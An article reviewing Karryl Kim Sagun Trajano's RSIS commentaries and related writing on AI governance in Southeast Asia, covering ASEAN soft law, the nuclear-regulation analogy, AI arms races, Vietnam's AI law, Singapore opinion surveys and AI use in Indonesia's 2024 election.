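# Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano's RSIS commentaries on artificial intelligence and security

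## The author, the series and the list of pieces

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She writes short policy articles on emerging technology and security. Between August 2023 and May 2026 she published eight articles on artificial intelligence, some with colleagues, in a numbered series called the RSIS Commentaries. In the earliest, *How ASEAN can Contribute to International AI Governance Frameworks* (2023), she asked what Southeast Asian governments could learn from AI rules elsewhere. The most recent is about social networks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user with little or no supervision. The others cover nuclear regulation as a model for AI, an AI arms race, elections, the chatbot Grok, and the use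 of AI and data centres in space.

Trajano came to security studies from library and information science. According to her RSIS staff profile, she earned a bachelor's degree in that subject in 2007 and a master's in technology management in 2011, both at the University of the Philippines Diliman. Her doctorate (2019) is from NTU's Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information, where she also lectured on information management and worked as a research fellow in science, environmental and health communication. Her academic papers include one on the online harassment of women journalists in the Philippines and another, with Brendan Luyt, on polarisation over the Wikipedia biography of Ferdinand E. Marcos. The profile lists her areas of expertise as emerging technologies, public opinion, disinformation, and the management of information and technology. Given this background, it is unsurprising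 that she often writes about false information and public trust.

Trajano works in Future Issues and Technology (FIT), an RSIS research cluster for questions where science and technology meet national security. RSIS uses FIT to try out topics that could become new research areas, and lists AI and data, geopolitics, space, biotechnology and quantum technologies among the cluster's current interests. FIT's staff page names only two people besides Trajano: Benjamin Ang, who heads both FIT and the school's Centre of Excellence for National Security, and associate research fellow Ysa Marie Therese Cayabyab. Both have co-written pieces with her. Outside RSIS, Trajano writes mostly for *The Interpreter*, the online magazine of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Her Lowy Institute author page, *Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano*, describes her specialism as policy research on AI, space, quantum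 technology and novel energy sources, with a focus on the Asia-Pacific.

### What an RSIS Commentary is

Each RSIS commentary opens with a notice. The one above Sagun-Trajano and Ang's *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023) describes the series as a platform for "timely and, where appropriate, policy-relevant commentary and analysis" of current issues. It adds that the authors' views are their own and do not represent the official position of RSIS. Trajano's proposal for a new international agency for AI is therefore not an official RSIS position.

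Trajano's two earliest AI commentaries each open with a synopsis of a few lines and run to just over a thousand words under a few subheadings. Neither has footnotes, so a reader who doubts a claim has to find the law, speech or strategy behind it. The RSIS series had reached number 148 for 2026 by 9 July, on subjects from the Strait of Hormuz to youth radicalisation, and Trajano wrote or co-wrote four of those commentaries. In the reference numbers, CO stands for the series, the next two digits for the year and the last three for the place in that year's run, so CO26015 is number 15 of 2026.

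RSIS has several other formats, and Trajano has used most of them. An IDSS Paper comes from the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, one of the school's research centres, and has a number beginning with IP. It looks much like a commentary, and the practical difference is who edits and issues it. Abdul Rahman's *AI in Defence* (2025), for instance, has a synopsis, a "Commentary" heading and nearly the same disclaimer as a commentary, with the institute's name added.

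Each Future Issues bulletin collects short articles by several authors on one theme, under the running title *Science, Technology and Security*. The January 2026 bulletin, on AI-enabled crime, includes an article by Trajano, Ang and Cayabyab, and others on Australia's response, on automation and cybercrime in Southeast Asia, and on the difficulty of attributing attacks. Earlier bulletins covered AI, space, energy and quantum technology.

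Trajano has written three policy reports on AI, each a separate study of one subject. The first is a Singapore case study of AI in space technologies (October 2024, with Iuna Tsyrulneva and Sean Chua). The second covers public opinion about AI in Singapore (September 2025), and the third covers ethical engagement and public support for AI governance there (May 2026, with Cayabyab).

### ASEAN, soft law and the ASEAN AI Guide

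Many of the commentaries address the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Unlike the European Union, ASEAN decides by consensus and has no parliament that can legislate for its members, which matters for everything Trajano recommends. The chair rotates annually among member states and gives its holder some say over the agenda. The Philippines holds it in 2026 (Modern Diplomacy, *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, 2026), and Singapore takes over in 2027 (CNA, *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair*, 2026).

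ASEAN has so far handled AI through soft law, meaning guidelines and declarations that states agree to but are not legally bound by. No court or inspector enforces these texts, but states at very different stages of development can sign the same document and revise it without reopening a treaty. ASEAN has taken the same approach to military AI. In February 2025 its defence ministers adopted a joint statement on cooperation over AI in defence, which Abdul Rahman took as the starting point for proposals on what member states' armed forces should do next.

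The main civilian text is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the ASEAN AI Guide), released in February 2024. It is non-binding, as expected. ISEAS (2023), a research institute in Singapore, had predicted that any ASEAN-wide policy would rest on "best practices by design" rather than legally binding rules, unlike the AI Act that the European Union was then preparing. Trajano's *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (2025), a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US institute, lists the Guide's seven principles: transparency, fairness, security, reliability, privacy, accountability and human centricity. She presents the Guide as an attempt to catch up, since the region's main digital plan, the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, does not mention AI in its 140 pages. Fong's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (2026) records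 that a supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, followed about a year after the Guide.

Commentators disagree about whether guidance of this sort is enough. In January 2026, Modern Diplomacy published a piece calling for binding ASEAN rules on the grounds that regulation in the region is fragmented and that ASEAN has yet to deal with this. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* takes a more patient view. It allows that a flexible approach could work and that other regional bodies, such as the African Union, might learn from it, but also that it could end as a cautionary tale. Its main condition is that ASEAN's guidance be compatible with standards elsewhere, because about 97 per cent of the region's businesses are small or medium-sized and would struggle to trade across borders under conflicting rules. Compatible standards would help honest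 exporters but would do much less about companies or political operators with no wish to comply, who are the subject of several of Trajano's later pieces.

### The commentaries on AI

The table lists Trajano's RSIS Commentaries on AI up to 9 July 2026. Details of earlier publication come from her staff profile and RSIS's *External Publications for the Year*.

| Number | Date | Title | Co-author | Earlier publication |
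|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO23111 | 14 August 2023 | How ASEAN can Contribute to International AI Governance Frameworks | None | None known |
| CO23134 | 21 September 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Governance: Lessons from Decades of Nuclear Regulation | None | None known |
| CO23183 | 14 December 2023 | We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now | Benjamin Ang | *The Straits Times*, 8 December 2023 |
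| CO24023 | 16 February 2024 | AI and Elections: Lessons for Southeast Asia | Nuurrianti Jalli | None known |
| Unconfirmed | 22 December 2025 | SpaceAI for Sustainability | Unconfirmed | None known |
| CO26015 | 27 January 2026 | Grok – An Emerging AI Governance Moment for Southeast Asia | None | *The Interpreter*, 19 January 2026 |
| CO26029 | 24 February 2026 | Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Advantage: Is Space the Next Frontier? | Iuna Tsyrulneva | *The Interpreter*, 13 February 2026 |
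| CO26115 | 28 May 2026 | Why Agentic AI Social Networks are a Southeast Asian Concern | Ysa Marie Cayabyab | *The Interpreter*, 26 May 2026 |

Four of the eight commentaries were first published elsewhere, between two and eleven days before RSIS issued them. The arms race commentary kept its title, but the three from 2026 are easy to count twice because *The Interpreter* ran them under different titles: "What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance", "Can Southeast Asia extend its AI data centre advantage into Space?" and "ASEAN Isn't Yet Ready for the AI Agent Swarm". The Singapore broadcaster CNA then republished the Grok article.

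The commentaries fall into two clusters by date, with a 22-month gap between the one on elections and the one on space and sustainability. Trajano kept writing about AI during that time, but in other formats.

### Related short pieces

| Date | Title | Where | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | Science, Technology and Security: AI | Future Issues | Benjamin Ang, Aaron Maniam, Simon Chesterman, Shashi Jayakumar |
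| 28 May 2024 | How ASEAN Can Contribute to AI Governance for Good | Council of Councils | None known |
| March or April 2025 | Southeast Asia faces AI influence on elections | *The Strategist* | Adhi Priamarizki |
| 1 May 2025 | Disasters and Disinformation: AI and the Myanmar 7.7 Magnitude Earthquake | IDSS Paper IP25055 | Keith Paolo Catibog Landicho |
| September 2025 | Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance | National Bureau of Asian Research | None known |
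| 26 January 2026 | Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security | Future Issues | Benjamin Ang, Ysa Marie Cayabyab |
| 3 February 2026 | Keeping the human in the loop (on AI and teaching) | British International Studies Association | Chris Featherstone and six others |
| 25 May 2026 | Powering the AI Era (on nuclear power) | Future Issues | Ysa Marie Cayabyab, Benjamin Ang |

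RSIS dates the article in *The Strategist*, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, to 4 March 2025 on Trajano's profile and to 2 April 2025 on the FIT page.

Trajano's work outside AI includes commentaries on red hydrogen for aviation (April 2024, with Alvin Chew), space technologies for public health (May 2024) and nuclear terrorism in the Philippines (CO26102, May 2026, with Andrea Luz Garcia Nery). Trajano has also written about quantum technology for *The Interpreter* and RSIS.

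### Names that cause confusion

Anyone searching for these pieces needs two spellings of Trajano's name. The author notes of 2023, including the one under RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), spell it "Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano", with a hyphen, while her current RSIS profile uses "Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano". Library catalogues have kept the older form. One in Malaysia lists the arms race commentary under Sagun-Trajano and Ang and dates it 2024, although RSIS issued it in December 2023. RSIS also often omits Cayabyab's surname, listing her as "Ysa Marie". Cayabyab alone wrote CO26031, on AI-generated sexual content, which RSIS published a day after Trajano's commentary on data centres in space.

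A search for "Trajano", "RSIS" and "AI" will bring up both Karryl Trajano and Julius Cesar Imperial Trajano, a different person who also writes for RSIS on similar subjects. He published a commentary called "Biosecurity in the Age of AI" with a colleague, Jeselyn, in May 2025. In 2026 he wrote one on nuclear energy and another on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which appeared three weeks after her piece on nuclear terrorism. The two also have neighbouring chapters in a 2026 essay collection, *Wiring the Domains*, his on biosecurity and hers on red hydrogen.

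## Rules for AI: the 2023 commentaries on ASEAN, nuclear regulation and an arms race

Trajano published three commentaries on AI rules in the second half of 2023, while governments were working out how to respond to ChatGPT and similar systems. In each, she wanted states to agree on common international rules and gave reasons why they would find this difficult.

### What ASEAN could learn from others

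RSIS published CO23111 on 14 August 2023. Four weeks earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the Security Council to take a universal approach to AI governance, and in June ASEAN's members had announced that they would write a regional guide by 2024. Trajano wanted ASEAN's members to look first at what larger powers were doing, because there was little within the region to copy. Thailand had only draft laws, Indonesia's national AI strategy was waiting for the president's signature, and the Philippines and Malaysia were still planning.

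Trajano called the EU's approach risk-based, the US approach rights-based and China's content-based. The EU's proposed AI Act would ban some uses of AI, set conditions for high-risk ones and regulate the rest lightly. The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, lists principles to protect civil rights and democratic values but is not binding. China's draft measures on generative AI, from April 2023, forbade output that subverts state power or incites separatism, and also offered protection against ethnic hatred and leaks of personal data. They made providers answerable for the legality and truthfulness of the output and the training data, a requirement Trajano had not yet seen in any Western measure. Users who broke the rules would lose the service but face no legal penalty.

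These labels still help distinguish the three systems, but some of the details were unreliable even then. China had published the final version of its measures in July 2023, a month before the commentary appeared, and they took effect the day after the commentary. Trajano also described the EU as trying to get all its member states to sign the AI Act, but an EU regulation doesn't need their signatures. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act, and it entered into force in August 2024. She was right that the proposal had gaps, and the final Act includes a right to complain, which she had found missing.

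Trajano expected universal rules to take time. Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder and puts pressure on ASEAN countries to take sides. Democracies and autocracies may disagree about what AI should be allowed to do. Self-interest is another obstacle, because countries that are behind want to develop AI first and regulate it later, while those ahead don't want new rules to slow them down.

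She made four recommendations. ASEAN should join the UN organisation that would oversee AI, once it existed. In the meantime, its members should cooperate and share more information, especially among the government bodies responsible for AI. Each country should study expert and public opinion to understand both the technology and the settings in which people will use it. Finally, ASEAN should take a balanced approach that manages risk, recognises rights and oversees the trustworthiness of content without stifling innovation. This last recommendation in effect combines the European, American and Chinese approaches, but it doesn't help a drafter where they conflict, as they do over political speech.

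For regional cooperation, Trajano suggested starting with AI Verify, a toolkit that Singapore launched in 2022 for testing AI systems. A company runs technical tests on its own model to measure, for instance, whether it treats different groups of people fairly and copes with unusual inputs. Process checks record how the company manages the system. The company can show the resulting report to customers or regulators. There is no pass mark, and the early versions could not test generative AI, the technology that had started the rush to regulate. In June 2023 Singapore set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the toolkit with international partners. ASEAN countries can use the same test without adopting the same law, but the test is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline to take it.

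### The IAEA as a model

CO23134, which RSIS published on 21 September 2023, is about the kind of UN body ASEAN might join. The idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, was popular that summer. In May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it. In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a model, and Guterres soon backed a similar AI watchdog.

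Trajano began with how slowly nuclear regulation came about. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called for it before a US Senate committee in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the IAEA was not founded until July 1957. She partly excused the delay because governments had developed the bomb in secret. She saw no such excuse with AI, because people discuss its dangers openly and anyone can use it.

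She drew three lessons from the IAEA:

- A single agency, ideally under the UN, could bring American, European, Chinese and ASEAN rules closer together. She used the name "International Artificial Intelligence Agency" for it.
- Governments and companies should share information, as the IAEA does on reactors and nuclear data. Industry now produces more AI systems than academia, so regulation will probably depend on company standards as well as state laws.
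- Countries that are ahead should help the others to build capacity. The IAEA does this through education and training, human resource development, knowledge management and knowledge networks, and Trajano thought that all four could carry over to AI.

This list does not include inspection, the IAEA's best-known job. Her proposal is therefore more modest than the phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests, and easier to defend, because an agency can align rules, circulate information and train officials without being able to find a hidden AI model.

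Trajano acknowledged limits to the comparison. She called the threat from AI "stealthier", because criminals can use it from any ordinary-looking office and a rogue state could launch an AI-powered attack anonymously. By contrast, a state that even threatened to use a nuclear weapon would cause an international crisis. Nuclear power plants are enormous, and their accidents are hard to miss. She conceded that IAEA regulation is far from perfect and that some states over-regulate or politicise nuclear technology despite it. Nuclear technology is also mature, so AI regulators would have to make some mistakes of their own. Still, nuclear technology has advanced under tight rules and close scrutiny, and she took this as grounds for optimism about AI.

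### Two arms races

In CO23183, from December 2023, Sagun-Trajano and Ang were gloomier. They described a military race, in which major countries compete to build AI-guided weapons, and a commercial one, in which technology companies and powerful states compete for economic dominance. In the commercial race, companies release tools without adequate safeguards because everyone wants to be first to market. They gave the example of a man in China who thought he was sending money to a friend but lost 4.3 million yuan (more than S$800,000) to a criminal using a face-swapping deepfake.

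Their main fear about the military race was "hyperwar". If two armies hand decisions to automated systems, each system reacts to the other faster than any commander can follow, and a small clash could escalate before a human steps in. They compared this to the "flash crashes" that automated traders cause in financial markets by reacting to one another. The comparison is good, although an exchange can suspend trading and cancel bad trades, and armies have no equivalent safeguard for missiles.

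Many people wanted a treaty for AI like the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), with a body like the IAEA to inspect for violations. Sagun-Trajano and Ang pointed out that the NPT left five states with their weapons, that a handful of others never signed, and that more than 12,000 warheads remain. They thought governments could do better with AI if they acted before it "takes off in a big way". But they also saw three ways in which AI is harder to police:

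- Private companies often develop and distribute AI, and a treaty between states has limited effect on them. Governments had already struggled to regulate social media companies.
- Nuclear weapons require reactors and enrichment plants, whereas developers can build AI in an ordinary office, where inspectors would struggle to detect it.
- A nuclear test is conspicuous. Someone can test a harmful AI tool quietly, for example by flooding the internet with anonymous hate speech.

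They thought cooperation between the United States and China would help most, but considered it improbable while each was trying to hold the other back. They therefore looked to international bodies, and welcomed the UN's new advisory body of 38 experts, the declaration from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and guidelines for secure AI development that 18 countries, including Singapore, had endorsed in November. China and Russia had no part in the guidelines. They also wanted armed forces to keep humans in control of their AI systems, companies to test their products, regulators to hold those companies responsible, and academics, journalists and the public to keep up the pressure.

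Much of this depends on persuasion. Sagun-Trajano and Ang admitted that the major powers were unlikely to restrain themselves without outside pressure or the certainty of mutual destruction. As an example of successful outside pressure, they cited the demand that company executives commit to net-zero emissions. That is a weak precedent, since executives sacrifice much less by making a pledge than Washington or Beijing would by giving up a military advantage.

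### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics had attacked the IAEA model before Trajano wrote about it. In June, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against it in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a London think tank. They argued that nuclear war was a known danger from the start, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential one, and that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harms already happening to minorities and people in developing countries. Their technical argument holds whatever one thinks of the existential risk. Nuclear weapons require plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar substances, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, but AI is mostly software, so there is nothing comparable to find.

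Afina and Lewis wanted an international agency that resembled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence for governments, or the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its standards. They suggested staged releases and audits for AI products, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a broader case against the nuclear model. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that no country can monopolise its ingredients. It also argues that AI's military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position immediately. The nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which depends on controlling something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips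 come closest, because one company in Taiwan makes most of them using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, gave a more favourable assessment after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits: the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is hard to monitor, AI moves faster than institutions do, and no event has united governments over AI as Hiroshima did over the bomb. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives analysts a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, alerts them to past failures, and makes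 ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

The objection about monitoring hardly affects CO23134, which does not rely on inspections, but it does weaken the case for an NPT for AI, as Sagun-Trajano and Ang recognised. Hatz's review raises two further problems for their commentary. Scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, although its military uses may produce one, so "commercial AI arms race" is a doubtful label. Nuclear history also gives little support to the hope that early action is easier. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT came two decades later, when each superpower could already destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

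### Can anyone build AI in an ordinary office?

In CO23134, published in September, Trajano wrote that criminals could use AI from an ordinary office. She and Ang used the office example again in CO23183 in December, this time to say that people could develop AI there.

The September claim is true, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen it. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), no inspector can get them back. Hatz notes that this has no direct parallel in the nuclear world.

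The December claim is wrong for the most advanced models. Companies train these on huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a town. Some of these centres are in Trajano's region. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* records that in 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand and Microsoft announced $2.2 billion of investment in Malaysia. Even Afina and Lewis, who thought AI close to impossible to contain, accepted that training can require supercomputers. Several of the studies Hatz reviewed therefore propose monitoring chips instead of uranium. One of them, Baker's 2023 paper on arms control, concludes that this could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties has been. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, but a large data centre is difficult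 to hide.

An inspectorate could therefore help while a company is training a frontier model, but it could do very little after someone has released a capable one, and it would not have helped the man who lost 4.3 million yuan.

### What became of the recommendations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all governments. The panel summarises evidence and has no power to inspect or make rules. This arrangement is much closer to what Afina and Lewis wanted than to an IAEA for AI, which the UN has not created. The Dialogue could still do some of the aligning and information sharing that Trajano had in mind.

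Regional cooperation has gone further, though mostly in written plans and agreements. Modern Diplomacy reports that in March 2025 ASEAN supplemented its two AI guides with a Responsible AI Roadmap that runs to 2030. Negotiators finished negotiating an ASEAN digital economy agreement in May 2026, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Translating AI Principles into Practice in Indonesia*.

By 2025 Trajano was calling for binding rules. In August she and Ang wrote "Soft but Ethical: The ASEAN Way to Data Protection and AI Governance" for the Safer Internet Lab. RSIS summarises the paper as a call for ASEAN to balance innovation with binding safeguards. In September, in her brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Trajano reviewed each member state and found that none had a dedicated, binding AI law. She accepted that soft law had suited a region where Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos were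 still at an early stage, but argued that countries should move to binding rules once they were ready. She considered Singapore ready because it had already made its Cybersecurity Act work, and she warned that it risked setting "a negative example" if it held back on AI. She thought binding law would reassure investors and close gaps that bad actors exploit.

The brief is less convincing on how one country's law would spread to the rest. Trajano cited ASEAN's cybersecurity cooperation strategy as evidence that its members can coordinate on technology, but that strategy is voluntary.

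Vietnam moved first, passing a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, three months after the brief. In the National Assembly, 429 of 434 deputies supported it, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and Hogan Lovells' *Vietnam’s AI law now in force* notes that it also applies to foreign companies. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), which also warns that many provisions are vague and await clarification from the government. It is therefore too early to judge how well the law works. Trajano's survey had missed a sign that it was coming. Vietnam had already put general rules on AI into a law on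 the digital technology industry in June 2025, and the new act replaces those rules.

Other countries have been slower. Indonesia, whose strategy was awaiting a signature in 2023, had two draft presidential regulations on AI pending in mid-2026. Tech for Good Institute's *Consolidation Without Completion* (2026) attributes the delay to long consultations between ministries. Singapore continues to issue voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents. The region now has one demanding law alongside much looser regimes. This worries Hazremi Hamid, who works on AI governance at the ASEAN Secretariat. He told GovInsider, in *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?*, that companies and even states can exploit the weakest rules, which lowers standards for everyone.

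### Public opinion in Singapore

Trajano followed up one of the 2023 recommendations herself. *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (Trajano, Seet and colleagues 2025), published by RSIS on 18 September 2025, is the first of several reports on what people in Singapore think about AI. It used an online survey of residents aged 21 and over, recruited from a polling company's panels. By May 2024 the researchers had 1,014 valid responses out of 1,200, which they weighted by ethnicity.

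| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Somewhat or very familiar with AI | 44.8% |
| Say they have never used AI | 28.8% |
| Agree that AI will be used for good | 64.9% |
| Agree that AI will be used to cause harm | 50.8% |
| Neutral on whether AI can be ethically trusted | 38.1% |

When the researchers asked how AI might cause harm, 46.3% of the answers were about scams, cybercrime and other cybersecurity threats. Better-educated, younger and richer people were more familiar with AI, as were men. Trajano and colleagues suspected that many of those who said they had never used AI had done so without noticing. They also wrote that almost as many people were apprehensive about AI as were hopeful, but the gap was 14 percentage points. The survey was more than a year old when the report came out, so its figures for AI use are probably too low by now.

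In *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (RSIS, 21 November 2025), the same four researchers reported on a national online survey whose respondents broadly supported both AI and its regulation. Respondents trusted Singapore's government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI, but had little confidence in the United States, China or international organisations. In *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, Cayabyab and Trajano (2026) reanalysed the May 2024 responses and found that older people supported regulation more strongly, although they used AI less.

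The low confidence in international organisations is a problem for the 2023 proposals, which relied heavily on the UN. The November report recommends that trusted national institutions shape and carry out the rules.

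## Elections, disasters and sexual deepfakes

After 2023 Trajano wrote less about which body should govern AI and more about the harm people do with it. Two of her articles are about elections, one about the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, and one about the chatbot Grok. All four deal at least partly with deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

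### The forecast of February 2024

RSIS published CO24023, *AI and Elections* (2024), two days after Indonesia's general election of 14 February. Trajano wrote it with Nuurrianti Jalli, who teaches strategic communications at Oklahoma State University. They expected AI to bring a surge of election disinformation worldwide. They seem to have finished most of the text before the vote, because it doesn't mention the result or how Indonesians reacted to the fakes.

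Trajano and Jalli drew much of their evidence from the United States. In the 2016 presidential election, bots spread manipulated content, and Donald Trump's campaign used stolen data to target advertisements at narrow groups and discourage opponents from voting. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire to skip the primary and save their votes for November. Trajano and Jalli wrote that disinformation had "demonstrably" shifted attitudes and turnout and influenced final margins. That claim is too strong, because researchers still dispute whether the 2016 operations changed many votes, and Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary as a write-in candidate. They were more careful about who falls for fakes, rejecting the idea that only poorer or less educated voters do, since cloned voices have fooled the heads of large companies.

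From Indonesia they cited invented health claims in the mouth of a former health minister, and a video in which the late president Suharto urged people to vote for Golkar candidates. An earlier paper from RSIS (2024) names the uploader as Erwin Aksa, a Golkar politician, so the video's origin was no secret. The General Elections Commission took no position on AI in campaigning and left voters to separate fact from fabrication, which surprised Trajano and Jalli. They proposed a strategy with four parts:

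- Governments should deploy detection tools that draw on local information sources and use AI to find and neutralise AI-generated falsehoods. Trajano and Jalli conceded that such tools make mistakes, particularly when the meaning of a post depends on its context.
- The public should learn more about AI and about how knowledge is produced. Librarians and other information professionals could train people in public places, and those people would pass on what they had learned.
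- Countries should learn from earlier campaigns. The Philippine election of 2022 featured social media tactics similar to those Rodrigo Duterte had used in 2016. Trajano and Jalli thought this "could have been prevented" but did not explain how.
- AI policies should protect elections and leave room for electoral reform, and academics, companies, the media and the public should help to write them. The example was Singapore's request for international comments on its draft framework for generative AI.

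The part about libraries is the most distinctive and draws partly on Trajano's first career. But training a population takes years, and the commentary offers no rule that an electoral commission could apply at the next election.

### From deepfakes to microtargeting

A year later, Trajano had changed her mind about the main danger. In *Southeast Asia faces AI influence on elections*, Trajano and Priamarizki (2025) argued that overblown fears had distracted people from the real harms of the Indonesian election. While people watched for deepfakes, campaigns were free to use AI for microtargeting, tailoring messages to small groups of voters. RSIS gives two dates for the article, but 4 March must be the right one because another website had copied the text from The Strategist by 10 March.

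In microtargeting, a campaign uses personal data to sort voters into groups and guess what will influence each group. AI makes it cheap to write a different message for every group. The campaign then sends the messages through private channels or as "dark posts", which are advertisements shown to the chosen users but not on the advertiser's own page. Journalists and rival candidates can't easily rebut a message they haven't seen, and its recipients have nobody to check it with.

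CO24023 had mentioned microtargeting only in its account of Trump's 2016 campaign. Trajano and Priamarizki now made it the central problem. They also wrote that Indonesian campaigners used AI more often to improve a candidate's image than to attack an opponent. Prabowo Subianto's campaign presented him, a former general with a fierce reputation, as a cuddly grandfather who danced. Its AI-generated, doe-eyed cartoon of him appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers, and posts tagged with his name had some 19 billion views on TikTok, according to The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024). One 19-year-old shopkeeper told the reporter that she liked him because he was cuddly. *Time* magazine had called AI's effect on the 2024 elections underwhelming, partly because the viral deepfakes were so poor. Trajano and Priamarizki answered that AI content can work by being appealing,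 even if nobody believes it is real.

That is a good reply to *Time*, but it does little to support the claim about microtargeting, because a cartoon on billboards across the country is public, unlike a dark post. Trajano and Priamarizki wrote that microtargeting in Indonesia focused on the young, who by their figure made up about 60 per cent of the electorate. A group that large is hardly a narrow target, and they gave no example of a tailored message. Better evidence comes from nine senior campaign staff, who told Reuters that they used AI tools to make campaign art, follow opinion on social media, run chatbots and "target voters", according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). This confirms that targeting took place, but nobody has measured how much there was or whether it worked.

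CSIS's *Democracy in the Digital Age* attributes much of Prabowo's makeover to "buzzers", workers whom agencies pay to run fake social media profiles and amplify political messages. One researcher told Rappler that Prabowo had benefited from the conduct of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, whose son was Prabowo's running mate.

### Jalli and Wihardja on the same election

Jalli also returned to the election, this time with Maria Monica Wihardja, in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike either of Trajano's articles, it draws on a survey. ISEAS and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia interviewed people face to face as part of what ISEAS describes as a nationally representative two-wave panel. The interviewers presented all respondents with well-known deepfakes and asked whether the events in them had really happened.

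One was a video of Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would have raised his standing with Muslim voters. Nineteen per cent of respondents had seen it before and 28 per cent believed it. Another was an audio clip of the party chairman Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan, the candidate he was backing. Twenty-three per cent had heard it before and 18 per cent believed it. For the Suharto video, 14.5 per cent believed it. These figures show how many people a deepfake can fool, but they overstate how many it did fool during the campaign, because most respondents first saw or heard the clips in the interview.

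Belief also depended on political loyalty. People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe the clip that embarrassed him, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, income and religion. Muhtadi and Wihardja examine this pattern at greater length in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (2024). If deepfakes mostly persuade people who already dislike the victim, they will change fewer votes than Trajano and Jalli feared in February 2024, though they may still make opponents angrier with each other.

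Jalli and Wihardja therefore agree with much of the article in *The Strategist*. They too thought the cartoons might matter more than the fakes and admitted that the effect was hard to judge. On microtargeting they had a concrete detail: Prabowo's digital team ran a website and app on which supporters could generate pictures of themselves with the candidates, but only after handing over personal information. They described the use of that data for targeting as a risk and did not claim that it had happened. They still took deepfakes seriously, and they expected future campaigns to combine the two methods, with a fake candidate addressing each voter individually and chatbots holding conversations with voters one at a time. (Trajano took up automated persuasion again in 2026, in her commentary on networks of AI agents.)

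### What the election articles wanted governments to do

Trajano and Priamarizki wanted rules "more binding than a guide or roadmap", but they opposed blanket bans, which they called "an easy cop-out" that could drive the use of AI underground. They noted that Indonesia's Constitutional Court had prohibited AI in political campaigns. The January 2025 ruling is narrower and concerns pictures of candidates that AI has altered excessively. They also wrote that when OpenAI banned campaign use of its tools, Prabowo turned to Midjourney, an image generator. But CFR points out that Midjourney's terms also forbade political campaigning, and that Prabowo's digital coordinator said the campaign's platform ran on OpenAI's technology. Both companies had a ban and neither enforced it well, so the example supports better enforcement at least as much as it counts against bans.

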